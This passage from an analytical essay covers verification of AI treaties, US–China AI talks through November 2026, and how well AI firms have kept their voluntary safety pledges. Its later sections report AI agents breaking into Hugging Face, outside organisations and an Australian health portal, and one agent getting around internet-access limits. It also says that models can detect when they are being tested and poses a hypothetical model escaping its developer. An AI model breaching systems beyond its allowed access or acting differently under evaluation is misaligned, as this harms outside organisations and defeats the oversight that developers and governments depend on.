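These benefits come only after governments have retired the existing chips. Until then, inspectors would have to find those chips and confirm that nobody was training on them, with tools that Fithian says are still in development. His co-author Wesley Holliday thinks political willingness may be the hardest part. The researchers also concede that leaders may lack the patience to keep cooperating, and that a pause might fail without a sufficiently complete census of chips. They study only the case in which each country wants to pause if it can confirm that the other is pausing too. Their proposal therefore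 addresses the problem of assurance, but not the case of a government that would rather keep developing AI whatever its rival did.

More efficient training is the main threat to a ten-year pause. For example, if the compute needed for a given model halved every year, a run that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 100 of the same chips after ten years. Inspectors would have little chance of finding such a small group, so the pause would probably need to limit research as well as hardware.

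Realists might add that the pause would affect the United States and China differently. Fithian says China as a whole has less AI hardware than OpenAI. If the United States could run many more copies of the approved models, it would keep a considerable economic and military advantage even though neither side was training new ones.

### When detection exposes secrets

An August 2026 article in War on the Rocks questions whether better tools would solve the political problem. It considers a fairly modest agreement in which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance but could still carry them out. A joint office would compare reports of chip use with inventories and ask for access if something looked wrong.

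Even summary reports could reveal a lot. A series of reports might show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and patterns of outages might show how reliable a country's computing is. An analyst could combine the reports with satellite images and data on hiring and supply chains to estimate when a new model would be ready. AI makes such analysis easier, and a rival could store the reports to study later with better systems.

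The article's central claim is that solving one verification problem can make another worse. If a government limits what inspectors learn, it leaves more doubt about compliance. Domestic opponents can use that doubt to demand more intrusive inspections, which expose more secrets. On this argument, the agreement needs "filterability", meaning that inspectors receive only the evidence of compliance and that the inspected country can confirm this. The article concedes that it is still conjecture whether anyone could achieve this against a rival state.

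The argument is strongest for rules about how laboratories use their chips, because inspectors checking such rules need information about the work itself. It is weaker for counts of new chips, which reveal the size of a country's computing capacity but little about its research. Inspecting a whole laboratory involves no filter, but a hardware-enabled guarantee would be a form of filter if both sides trusted it.

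### Research that needs few chips

Algorithmic research is harder to check than large training runs. Scher cites an estimate that developers needed the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips for about half of the innovations in the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small.

Researchers need more computing power to confirm that an idea works at full scale, so inspectors could look for new methods by reviewing the code for every training run on monitored chips. A secret project might still discover a better algorithm, but it could not easily use the largest data centres to apply it. This check would not help if the project also had a large secret data centre.

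Scher lists 28 possible measures, from search warrants to automated code review. He thinks that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the frontier, and guesses that a criminal ban would cut their combined effort to 1–10 per cent of its previous level, though he calls this figure speculative. Even if it were right, a secret state project might account for much of the remaining research.

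AI systems that do research themselves would weaken many of these measures. A secret project now needs both chips and experts, any of whom might talk. If AI could replace the experts, the project would need only chips, and there would be fewer potential whistleblowers. Inspectors could monitor what AI systems do in known data centres, which would raise fewer legal objections than monitoring people. But a capable system can run on relatively few chips, so inspectors would have to monitor almost all chips. Inference-only chips would not fully solve this unless they ran only models that could not do research, since an AI system can work on research without training a new model.

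Inspectors might instead test new models for unexplained gains in ability. Both governments would need to know that the model under test was the one in use, and existing chips may not be secure enough for anyone to prove it. Scher adds that models can increasingly detect when someone is testing them, so a surprising result would justify an investigation but could not prove a breach. Testing also cannot reveal a model that its developer keeps secret.

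### What governments could check, and when

These assessments support different conclusions for different agreements. The timing below is a judgment based on the evidence above, not a forecast from any one source, and it assumes that both governments cooperate with inspectors.

| Agreement | When governments could check it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking new AI chips | Now | Production might spread to more places |
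| Declaring large data centres | Now | A count cannot show that the list is complete |
| Capping the very largest training runs | Now, with intrusive inspection; in several years, with less exposure | Large hidden sites and more efficient training |
| Limiting research in known laboratories | Now, if rivals' inspectors may read almost everything | Exposure of commercial and military secrets |
| Replacing training chips with inference-only ones | Later, after a census of existing chips | The transition and more efficient training |
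| Capping small training runs everywhere | Not foreseeably | Small groups of chips |
| Banning algorithmic research everywhere | Not foreseeably | Research that needs few chips or people |

Governments could begin the technical work on verification before agreeing to any limits. The Washington think tank IFP recommends that the United States use its dialogue with China to prepare ways of checking compliance with rules on automated AI research.

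Institutionalists can reasonably blame poor monitoring for the absence of a ban on algorithmic research. Poor monitoring would be a much less convincing explanation for the absence of an agreement to track new chips, because inspectors could use existing methods to check compliance without seeing how laboratories train their models. If Washington and Beijing do not agree even to track chips, they more likely do not want the agreement or cannot settle who would gain from it, as realists would expect.

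## What states have agreed on AI, and whether it has bound them

By late November 2026 the United States and China had agreed to hold regular talks about AI, to set up a channel for reporting serious incidents and, according to Washington, to keep people in charge of major military operations. Nothing they had announced required either country to declare a training run, register its chips or hold back a model. These agreements are shallow, but the two governments started, stopped and resumed talks within three years, so the record offers some evidence about what makes them willing to deal with each other.

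### Geneva and Lima

The idea of an emergency line for AI dates from Joe Biden and Xi Jinping's meeting in Woodside, California, in November 2023. American and Chinese delegations met in Geneva the following May. Four participants told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese side treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and soon turned to the export controls that limit China's access to advanced chips. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the paper that Beijing naturally saw any American proposal for limits as "a trap".

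A realist would have predicted this, because China was behind and a limit on further progress might have locked in the American lead. But the talks could also have failed because China saw little danger to avoid, and American officials disagree about whether it did. Sullivan thinks Chinese leaders cared more about using AI across the economy than about building a system that matches people at every task, so the extreme risks seemed remote to them. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and attended the Geneva talks, doubts that China was so uninterested or unaware of the risks. He says it fell behind for other reasons, and Chinese laboratories complain of a shortage of computing power. Better evidence of danger could bring China to an agreement if Sullivan is right, but China may want chips in return if Remler is.

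In November 2024, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement covers only that decision, so both countries remain free to use AI in early warning and intelligence analysis, which shape what a leader decides. Press reports often overstate it as keeping AI out of nuclear command and control. The United States gave up nothing in Lima, because its 2022 nuclear posture review had already set a broader rule requiring human involvement in every action critical to informing or carrying out a president's decision. Outsiders know too little about China's command system to say whether China gave up anything. Neither country could check the other's compliance without seeing some of its most secret software.

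Sullivan says he urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the dialogue, but that it did not seem particularly interested. The talks lapsed. Institutionalists can fairly say that one round of talks, with no staff or schedule, was hardly a regime, so its end barely tests their theory. The lapse is also hard to explain under Waltz's version of realism, in which states' conduct follows the distribution of power. The balance of power between the two countries barely changed that winter, but a new American government saw the national interest differently.

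### The revival after Mythos

In spring 2026, officials in Washington and Beijing were alarmed by Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with an unprecedented ability to break into computer systems. American officials told the Los Angeles Times that, before Trump's visit to Beijing in May, this shared alarm had prompted quiet discussions about an emergency channel. During the visit, the two leaders agreed to start talks on AI. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) describes the planned session as the first such dialogue under Trump.

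The two governments may have had different reasons to talk. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former American officials thought the talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators said that Washington wanted talks because it feared losing the race. Neither explanation requires a shared wish for restraint. The first also gives China a reason to say little. Coe and Vaynman identified the same problem with inspections, where evidence that reassures a rival may also help it.

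The Chinese and US teams met in September during trade consultations (Xinhua, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). Roytburg noted in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) that Trump was publicly rejecting such guardrails at the time. Days later Xi visited Washington, and the Chinese government published a list of eight outcomes (Xinhua, *中美达成八点成果共识*, 2026). The seventh commits the two countries to a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, another meeting in November and a channel for communicating about incidents.

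In its version, the White House calls the technology "super intelligence" and says both sides agreed to use the term. According to Mint, Beijing said only that it respected the American wording.

Neither government defined an incident. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which events would justify using the channel or what one side would tell the other. By mid-November, neither government had publicly said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

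The usefulness of a warning channel between Washington and Beijing depends largely on which incidents trigger it. Paul Triolo told VOA that one likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's threshold would probably produce more warnings, and each could reveal what an unreleased model can do. Chan's narrower threshold would often produce warnings about events the other country had already noticed. Even a broad definition would leave gaps, because AI agents also cause trouble in third countries. Australia has said that an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal, and a US-China channel would not have helped Australia.

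### What Shenzhen added

In a speech on 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent set out Washington's aims for its next meeting with China. He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command. He also warned against illusions about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

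Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, alongside the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Xi called on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump told NBC that they had agreed that at least minimal limits would be valuable. Asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not discussed definitions (張涵語, *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*, 2026). The next day he announced "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what they would contain, when the two countries would negotiate them or how they would apply.

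The most specific result was the understanding that no major military operation should begin without a human decision. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Bessent described it in a television interview, but it appears in no written statement released after the talks. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out that China's account of the meeting mentions human control of AI in general but no limits on military systems. The same article raises the question of whether a commander could approve a whole operation once or would have to confirm every strike.

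How much the promise would constrain a military depends on what kind of approval it requires. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's military has sought to use AI to decide and act faster than its opponents. Approving an operation in advance would hardly slow it down, but confirming every strike might. That disadvantage would be greatest in wartime, when neither side could inspect the other.

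| Step | What it required | Who could check | Cost of keeping it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva talks, May 2024 | Attendance | Both sides | Officials' time |
| Nuclear statement, November 2024 | Human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | Nobody outside each country's command | None for the United States; unknown for China |
| Dialogue, September 2026 | Meetings on risks and benefits | Both sides | Little, unless they share secrets |
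| Incident channel, September 2026 | A means of communication, with no published duty to use it | The sender, unless the other side sees the incident | Nothing until there is something to report |
| Military understanding, November 2026 | A human decision before major operations | Nobody, under any published procedure | Small or large, depending on the definition |
| "Joint guardrails", November 2026 | Nothing yet | Not applicable | None yet |

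### Summits, institutes and the United Nations

Larger groups of governments have agreed to other documents, most of which commit them to even less. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union, including the United States and China, recognised that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. They promised to cooperate but accepted no limits. In Seoul the following May, 27 countries and the EU, but not China, signed a ministerial statement on AI safety. In Paris in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China, signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain declined. In Delhi a year later, more than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a text built around voluntary initiatives. The head of the American delegation said at the same meeting that his government rejected global governance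 of AI.

Washington refused to sign one non-binding text and signed another within a year, although neither would have restricted its companies. Whether it signed is some evidence of its attitude to the wording and the politics of each summit, but not of its conduct. The Delhi declaration also seems hard for any government to break, so compliance with it cannot count as evidence for either account.

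The network of AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced models, has done more practical work. Nine countries and the EU formed it in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members first jointly tested Meta's Llama 3.1, and later tested AI agents and other models in several languages. They wanted to find out whether institutes in different countries would get the same results from the same tests. Any later agreement to limit dangerous abilities would need consistent results, because two governments cannot enforce a threshold that their laboratories measure differently. But China is not a member, and no developer has to change a model because of what the network finds. In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from the network's name in favour of measurement and evaluation.

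In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a yearly dialogue between governments, both limited to non-military AI. The United States was one of two countries to vote against the panel's members when the Assembly appointed them in February 2026. The panel could supply the shared facts that institutionalists think an agreement needs, as the scientists who reported on ozone loss did before DuPont gave up CFCs. But the US government may be less willing to accept findings from a panel whose members it opposed.

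Governments have also begun to form groups around the United States and China. *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’*, an editorial in Hong Kong's The Standard, describes two of them. The American-led Pax Silica, which aims to secure the AI supply chain and reduce dependence on China, has 26 signatories. China's World AI Cooperation Organization began with 29 members in July 2026 and soon had 37, mostly poorer countries. The editorial compares the two groups to NATO and the Warsaw Pact, but its own examples weaken the comparison. Pax Silica's declaration is not binding, Kazakhstan belongs to both groups, and Australia agreed to an AI dialogue with Beijing only days after signing a Pax Silica declaration. So far, membership doesn't seem to have stopped countries from dealing with the other side.

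### Whether anyone behaved differently

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 and expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that analysts thought the September summit mattered, despite the lack of breakthroughs, because it set up working groups that could keep disputes from escalating. Their view is a prediction about future conduct, as are most of the arguments governments have made for the dialogue.

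There is much less evidence that an agreement has already changed anything. The institutes have changed how some governments test AI, and they have agreed on methods that each would otherwise have had to develop alone. Trump has changed what he says, from rejecting guardrails in September to announcing joint ones in November. But KJZZ also reports that growing technology outages at home had led him to replace the White House's cyber director, so he might have softened his position without any encouragement from Xi.

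The best example of possible restraint involves chip sales. According to *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, a news report aggregated by HeadTopics, Trump put off tougher limits on these sales and told reporters that he did not want to insult China just before arriving there. If that was his reason, the prospect of another meeting delayed a measure that some of his own officials wanted, much as the repeated-game model would predict. But he was protecting the whole relationship, including a trade truce that American industry depends on for critical minerals. The AI dialogue may have had nothing to do with the delay, and a few weeks' delay is a small concession.

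But on 16 November the Commerce Department introduced rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres abroad. According to HeadTopics, Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil now need licences for such chips, though companies based in the United States are exempt. The rules took effect on the day that Trump and Xi met. Bessent and Marco Rubio, the Secretary of State, sat beside Trump in the meeting, and The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that their departments had helped to draft the rules.

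This did not breach any agreement, because neither country had promised to stop competing, but it shows how little the agreements covered. George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, told The Straits Times that farm trade was easier to advance than AI and chips, and that the two sides might start with farm trade to build trust (*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

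### Export controls as the alternative

A government that can deny its rival the means to build frontier AI has less need for an agreement with that rival. Export controls do not require China's consent or inspectors in its laboratories. They also suit a government that prioritises being ahead, because they are meant to widen its lead, while an agreement might only preserve it. Bessent told CNBC that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using.

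The controls also have limits. Nvidia's H200 is the most advanced chip that China can buy under licence, but Reuters reported Bessent as saying that Chinese companies had ordered few of them while they tried to develop their own. He thinks those companies are many years behind. Trump, however, said that if the United States did not sell chips to China, China would make them itself. Chinese commentators also expect further controls to speed up China's push for self-sufficiency, according to Asia Times. If they are right, the controls give Washington an advantage now but reduce its influence later, because a country that makes its own chips has less to gain from permission to buy American ones.

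Controls can also shut out everyone beyond the exporter's border, which agreements need not do. In June 2026 the United States briefly suspended foreign access to Anthropic models. Cutting off a model that runs on American servers takes effect much faster than withholding chips, which a buyer may have stockpiled. But a measure aimed at all foreigners also affects friendly countries and gives them a reason to look for a supplier that the United States can't cut off. China was by then trying to win over other countries with open-source models, which users can run on their own machines.

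Whether chip controls undercut cooperation depends partly on how they affect the gap between the two countries. In Gan's model, a follower short of compute takes longer to catch up, so controls would make a pause easier to police. But a follower that expects to do worse in a race also has more reason to cheat. The controls could therefore make a Chinese breach both slower and more tempting, and the model does not show which effect would be larger in practice.

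Geneva is the clearest evidence that controls obstruct talks, since the Chinese delegation wanted to discuss little else. But China later agreed to the September dialogue while the controls were in place, and Xi went ahead with the Shenzhen meeting three days after Washington tightened them. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures but left time for a settlement. Controls evidently do not rule out an agreement to talk, but they might rule out one under which China would reveal where its chips are, because the United States could use that information to find and close the routes by which China obtains them.

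To serve as leverage, the export controls would need to come with an offer of access, like the one the Montreal Protocol made to countries that joined. The United States has announced no such offer. Trump suggested that it might sell China Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, when they were no longer the most advanced, but he did not make the sale conditional on anything China did. Offering to sell more chips in exchange for a verified registry of Chinese data centres would use the controls as leverage, but it would also strengthen the rival they are meant to hold back.

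China has leverage too. The Standard cites the International Energy Agency's finding that China is the leading refiner of 19 of 20 strategic minerals, with an average share of about 70 per cent. Beijing's suspension of its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire in late November, and the trade truce was due to end on 10 January 2027. Either side can therefore punish the other quickly for breaching an AI agreement. But because the issues are linked, a dispute over minerals could also end the AI dialogue, much as the war in Ukraine ended inspections under New START.

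### Two readings of the record

On the realist reading, the two countries negotiated only when it suited their interests. Talks failed when only the United States feared runaway AI, lapsed under an American government that didn't want them, and resumed after one model frightened both countries. The commitments they made required them to give up little, and they kept competing where they had something to lose. McGuire, the former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship will allow, according to VOA.

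An institutionalist can accept that the shock of Mythos created the demand for an agreement and still argue that existing contacts helped the governments reach one. In September 2026 they adopted an emergency channel that their predecessors had discussed in 2023. Bessent, who ran the trade talks, worked on it at the meetings before Xi's visit, and the AI teams met alongside the trade negotiators. These contacts gave the governments a proposal, officials who knew each other and a deadline.

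The realist reading explains the timing better. If the earlier contacts had been decisive, they would probably have kept the dialogue alive in 2025, and they didn't. The institutionalist reading helps explain why the result took the form of a channel and a series of meetings, but two frightened governments could have thought of a telephone line without the Woodside summit. The September agreement also came four months after the May one, which is not especially fast. Neither reading has much support on whether the agreements are effective, because no commitment has yet required a government to do something it clearly did not want to do.

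The incident channel could provide that test. Suppose an unreleased American model escapes its developer's control and enters Chinese networks, and China has not noticed. By warning Beijing, Washington would reveal the model's abilities and its developer's failure. Call this cost c. It would also gain something at once, g, because China would be less likely to mistake the accident for an attack. If g is larger than c, even a realist expects a warning, and the channel only makes it quicker. If c is larger, Washington has a reason to warn only if silence would cost it future warnings from China, worth v. It should then send the warning when

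g + δv ≥ c,

where δ is the weight it gives to the future, as in the repeated game. With made-up values of 3 for c, 1 for g and 4 for v, the warning is worthwhile if δ is at least 0.5. A realist would expect silence, either because no government trusts its rival to return the favour or because it cares too much about what the rival would learn.

A warning sent in those circumstances would be good evidence that the channel had changed behaviour, especially if officials' records later showed that they had argued about the disadvantages of sending it. Observers would still have to rule out simpler explanations. A government might warn its rival because a newspaper was about to publish the story, or exaggerate an accident to advertise its models' power. Silence would also be hard to interpret, since outsiders might never learn that there had been anything to report.

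Other tests will be easier to observe. If the trade truce collapses in January and the AI teams keep meeting, the dialogue does not depend entirely on the bargain that produced it. If a military still waits for human approval in a conflict where waiting loses it an advantage, the Shenzhen understanding would deserve more credit than it has earned so far, unless commanders waited only because they feared the machine's mistakes. Another test will come when the next American president takes office in January 2029, since the last change of administration ended the talks.

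## What AI firms have promised, and what they did

A treaty on training runs, or even a channel for reporting incidents, would depend on what companies do. They have been making safety promises to governments since July 2023, and several groups have checked how well the companies have kept them.

### The White House promises of 2023

Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight promises to the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The promises included attacking their own models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), sharing information about risks, protecting model weights and marking content made by AI. The White House set no penalties and no way of monitoring what the companies did.

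In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no questions drawn from their promises, such as whether a company limits access to model weights to staff who need it. Two researchers answered each question independently, using only what the company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76 per cent of the 480 answers, and the whole team settled the rest. Vague wording in the promises caused much of the disagreement. The companies had promised to protect children, for example, without saying how.

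The average company earned 53 per cent of the points. OpenAI did best with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, and Apple did worst with 13.

| Promise | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-made content | 92% |
| Public reporting | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information about risks | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
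| Protecting model weights | 23% |

The top score overstates the companies' performance, because half of them make no audio or image models, so they had nothing to mark and received the points automatically. The other half averaged 84 per cent, which is still the best result for any promise.

The lowest score, for protecting model weights, is harder to interpret. The paper's abstract gives 17 per cent instead of 23, which is the difference that scoring one company, Palantir, at zero instead of full marks would make. Either way, at least ten companies had published nothing that earned a point. But a company that guards its weights well and keeps its methods secret scores the same as one that leaves its weights unguarded, and publishing every detail could help thieves. Governments face a similar problem when proving compliance would expose military secrets.

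The scores may therefore understate compliance. They may also include actions companies would have taken without the promises. The automated part of the search covered actions since the start of 2023, six months before anyone signed. The team also gave credit for any constructive step, so Meta earned the point on protecting children by working with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child exploitation.

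The scores suggest a selection effect. All 16 companies described what their models can do, which also helps to sell them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with a government, through agreements with the US AI Safety Institute. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 per cent, while those that signed in September averaged 45 per cent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already suited the promises better.

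Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74 per cent, compared with 41 per cent for the other companies. Institutionalists could credit the forum, which publishes guidance on keeping such promises. But its members include the largest developers, which have the most staff to write reports, so the comparison cannot show that membership made a difference.

### A deeper promise in Seoul

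At the Seoul summit in May 2024, companies promised to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. This is potentially a deep commitment, because it could require a company to give up a more advanced model. Each company also promised to publish a safety framework explaining how it would manage severe risks.

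According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), eight of the 20 signatories had not published a frontier safety policy, including all three Chinese signatories. METR's undated list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, shows that the French company Mistral and the American company Inflection had not done so either. Writing the policy is the easiest part of the commitment, so there is little reason to expect a company that has not written one to keep the harder parts, though some signatories may never build a model dangerous enough for the promise to matter.

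Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded the 12 frameworks that companies had published against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. The standard is demanding, since those industries have had decades to develop their methods. But a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 per cent, which means that much of the shortfall comes from omitting measures that at least one other company has already put in writing.

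Stelling and colleagues assessed companies' documents, not their conduct, and a company with a vague framework might still be careful. But most frameworks say that the company "may consider" pausing, or will do so "as appropriate", and none defines acceptable risk precisely enough for outsiders to check. Because of this vagueness, nobody could show whether a company had kept such a promise.

Several frameworks also let a company relax its standards if its rivals are less careful. Google DeepMind's allows the company to consider how much risk it would add compared with competitors. Before its 2026 revision, Anthropic's allowed the company to lower its safeguards if rivals lacked equivalent ones, because its own contribution to the risk would then be small. Conditional restraint also sustains cooperation in the repeated game, but in that game each player learns what the other has done. Under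 these frameworks, each company judges its rivals for itself and gains some freedom if it judges them careless. Once it lowers its own standard, its rivals have a lower standard to compare themselves with.

Two companies weakened their frameworks while the researchers were grading them. In February 2025 xAI promised to have outsiders test its safeguards. By August it had dropped the promise and changed "would" to "may" in several places. Google DeepMind's framework had given a doubling of the 2020–24 pace of AI research as an example of dangerous acceleration, but the new version mentions only acceleration beyond "historical rates". Neither company clearly justified its changes.

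The Future of Life Institute's later *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more than frameworks. Seven reviewers graded nine companies on evidence up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind received a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The institute also reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause on their own.

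Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI and that its panel includes prominent critics of the industry. Four of the companies did not answer its survey, and Mistral complained that the method penalises models that anyone can download and adapt. The grades depend on the reviewers' judgment, so they are less reliable than the finding about pauses, which anyone can check by comparing the old and new texts.

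Some evidence suggests that testing before release affects what companies do. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The companies accepted some burden, but they could still release the models, and fear of lawsuits or bad publicity might have led them to add the safeguards even if they had promised nothing.

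### Reporting to an intergovernmental body

The G7 agreed a code of conduct for AI developers in 2023 and later asked the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, to develop a way to monitor it. Since February 2025, companies have been able to submit reports, which the OECD publishes. This is an early form of mixed regime, in which governments wrote the code and companies report on how they follow it.

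*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reviews the first 24 reports. All the organisations were asked the same 39 questions, but their answers ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen described organisation-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of specific models, and one concentrated on its models. The results are hard to compare, and Bogen and colleagues recommend stronger verification. Nine of the reports came from Japan and seven from the United States. Only organisations based in countries with certain ties to the OECD or its partners can take part, which excludes those based in China.

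The OECD released a second version of the questions in May 2026. According to *Unmitigated?* (2026), it improves on the first but still has no questions about which AI risks companies face or which of their precautions address each risk.

Participants told the OECD that preparing a report improved coordination between their technical, legal and executive staff. According to the OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, they also objected strongly to anyone ranking the reports, because rankings could penalise honesty and discourage participation. This is a reasonable concern, since a company that expects a bad grade for admitting a weakness will probably admit less. But the scheme has no penalties, so its main source of pressure is reputation, which depends on comparing companies. If readers can't tell a careful company's report from a careless one's, both companies get the same credit for taking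 part.

### When a promise became expensive

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was the first framework of this kind. The original version committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Eleven other companies later adopted similar frameworks.

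On 24 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) released a third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy and said it had learned from the policy's benefits and shortcomings. The new version dropped the pledge to pause. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at the company, says that the policy had always allowed Anthropic to revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

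Anthropic had pledged to pause alone, not as part of a bargain with its rivals, and it withdrew the pledge openly and at length, so this was not quite defection. Under the payoffs in Gan's model, keeping such a pledge means accepting a payoff of 0.6 when racing would bring 1.0. Anthropic had also signed the Seoul commitments, which still oblige it not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it cannot keep below its thresholds. But Anthropic sets those thresholds itself, so a breach would be hard to prove.

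Realists can say that the pledge lasted only until it conflicted with the company's interests. Institutionalists can reply that they would not have expected it to last either, because no rival had promised anything in return and nobody was monitoring the industry. The executive's explanation fits the second view slightly better, since an agreement could commit rivals too. But a company that simply wanted to keep developing AI would probably give the same explanation.

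Later in 2026, two companies did pause some of their training. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a security test. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused one type of training for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned run of that type on hold until 28 August. Anthropic's models had also broken into outside organisations during tests, and the company said on 31 August that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, after another agent got around limits on its internet access, OpenAI said it would pause the remaining training in which its most capable models use tools.

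No agreement required these pauses, and neither company made its pause conditional on a rival's. Both had discovered that their systems were causing harm outside the company, which could bring lawsuits, lost customers and new regulation. Fudenberg and Koh's model of competing firms predicts such restraint when the danger to a leading firm's own profits is high enough. The companies chose what to pause and when to resume, and outsiders learned most of this from the companies themselves.

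Anthropic paused some training within about six months of dropping its promise to do so, so a recent accident was a better guide to its conduct than the promise. The pause is evidence that a leading firm will sometimes slow down in the middle of a race. It gives less reason to expect that an agreement could prevent the first serious accident, because companies would have to hold back before they had seen the harm. Better evidence for the effect of an agreement would be a company that paused because a rival had, or that stayed paused after fixing its own problem.

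### Who finds out first

In August 2026 OpenAI learned that one of its agents had entered a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It told the Australian government on 10 September, between 10 and 40 days later, depending on when in August it found out. The delay shows that a company can know about an incident in another country's systems for weeks before that country's government does. It does not prove that OpenAI was hiding anything, because a company needs some time to establish what an agent did.

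A warning channel between states cannot shorten that delay. The American government can warn China only about incidents it knows of, and it may know only what companies have told it. If companies promptly reported half of all incidents and the government passed on every report, China would hear about only half of them in time.

A weak reporting duty in one country can also make the other country less willing to warn it, because it can expect fewer useful warnings in return. In the earlier example, future warnings from China were worth 4, and Washington sent a warning that hurt its own interests if it gave the future a weight of at least 0.5. Suppose that Chinese companies told Beijing about only half of their incidents. The future warnings would then be worth 2, and Washington would have to value the future as highly as the present before it sent a warning.

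Companies have reason to stay silent about an accident, because reporting it may lose them customers and attract investigators, while most of the benefit goes to others. In 2023 the companies promised only to "work toward" sharing information with each other and with governments. A legal duty to report would have to define an incident, set a deadline, and carry a penalty larger than what a company would lose by reporting. It would also need to cover accidents abroad, since an American company might otherwise have no duty to tell its own government about harm it had caused in Australia.

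### Three ways of binding a company

Rost's *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) borrows a three-part test of accountability from the scholar Mark Bovens. Outsiders must be able to see what a company does, a competent body must be able to demand an explanation, and that body must be able to impose consequences. Rost judges that the American regulator of medical devices passes all three parts. It reviews devices before sale, holds public advisory hearings, and can recall a product. The table applies the test to recent attempts to bind AI companies.

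| | What outsiders can see | Who can demand an explanation | What a company risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord, September 2026 | What the company chooses to show | Nobody with legal power | Bad publicity |
| Evaluators inside the company | Unreleased models and internal records, if the company agrees | The evaluators, within the terms they accept | Bad publicity, if the evaluators may publish |
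| California's SB-53 | The company's published framework | The state | Up to $1 million per violation |
| EU AI Act | Documents and models that the European Commission asks for | The Commission | A fine of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, or loss of the EU market |

Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Meta and xAI signed the White House accord on 29 September. Homeland Security Newswire published *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, an analysis by someone who negotiated binding agreements with companies for CFIUS, the committee that reviews foreign investment in the United States. By law, those agreements must be effective, verifiable and enforceable. In the accord, by contrast, the signatories say they "believe" each company "should" adopt four layers of controls and audits, so a company could adopt none of them without breaking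 a promise.

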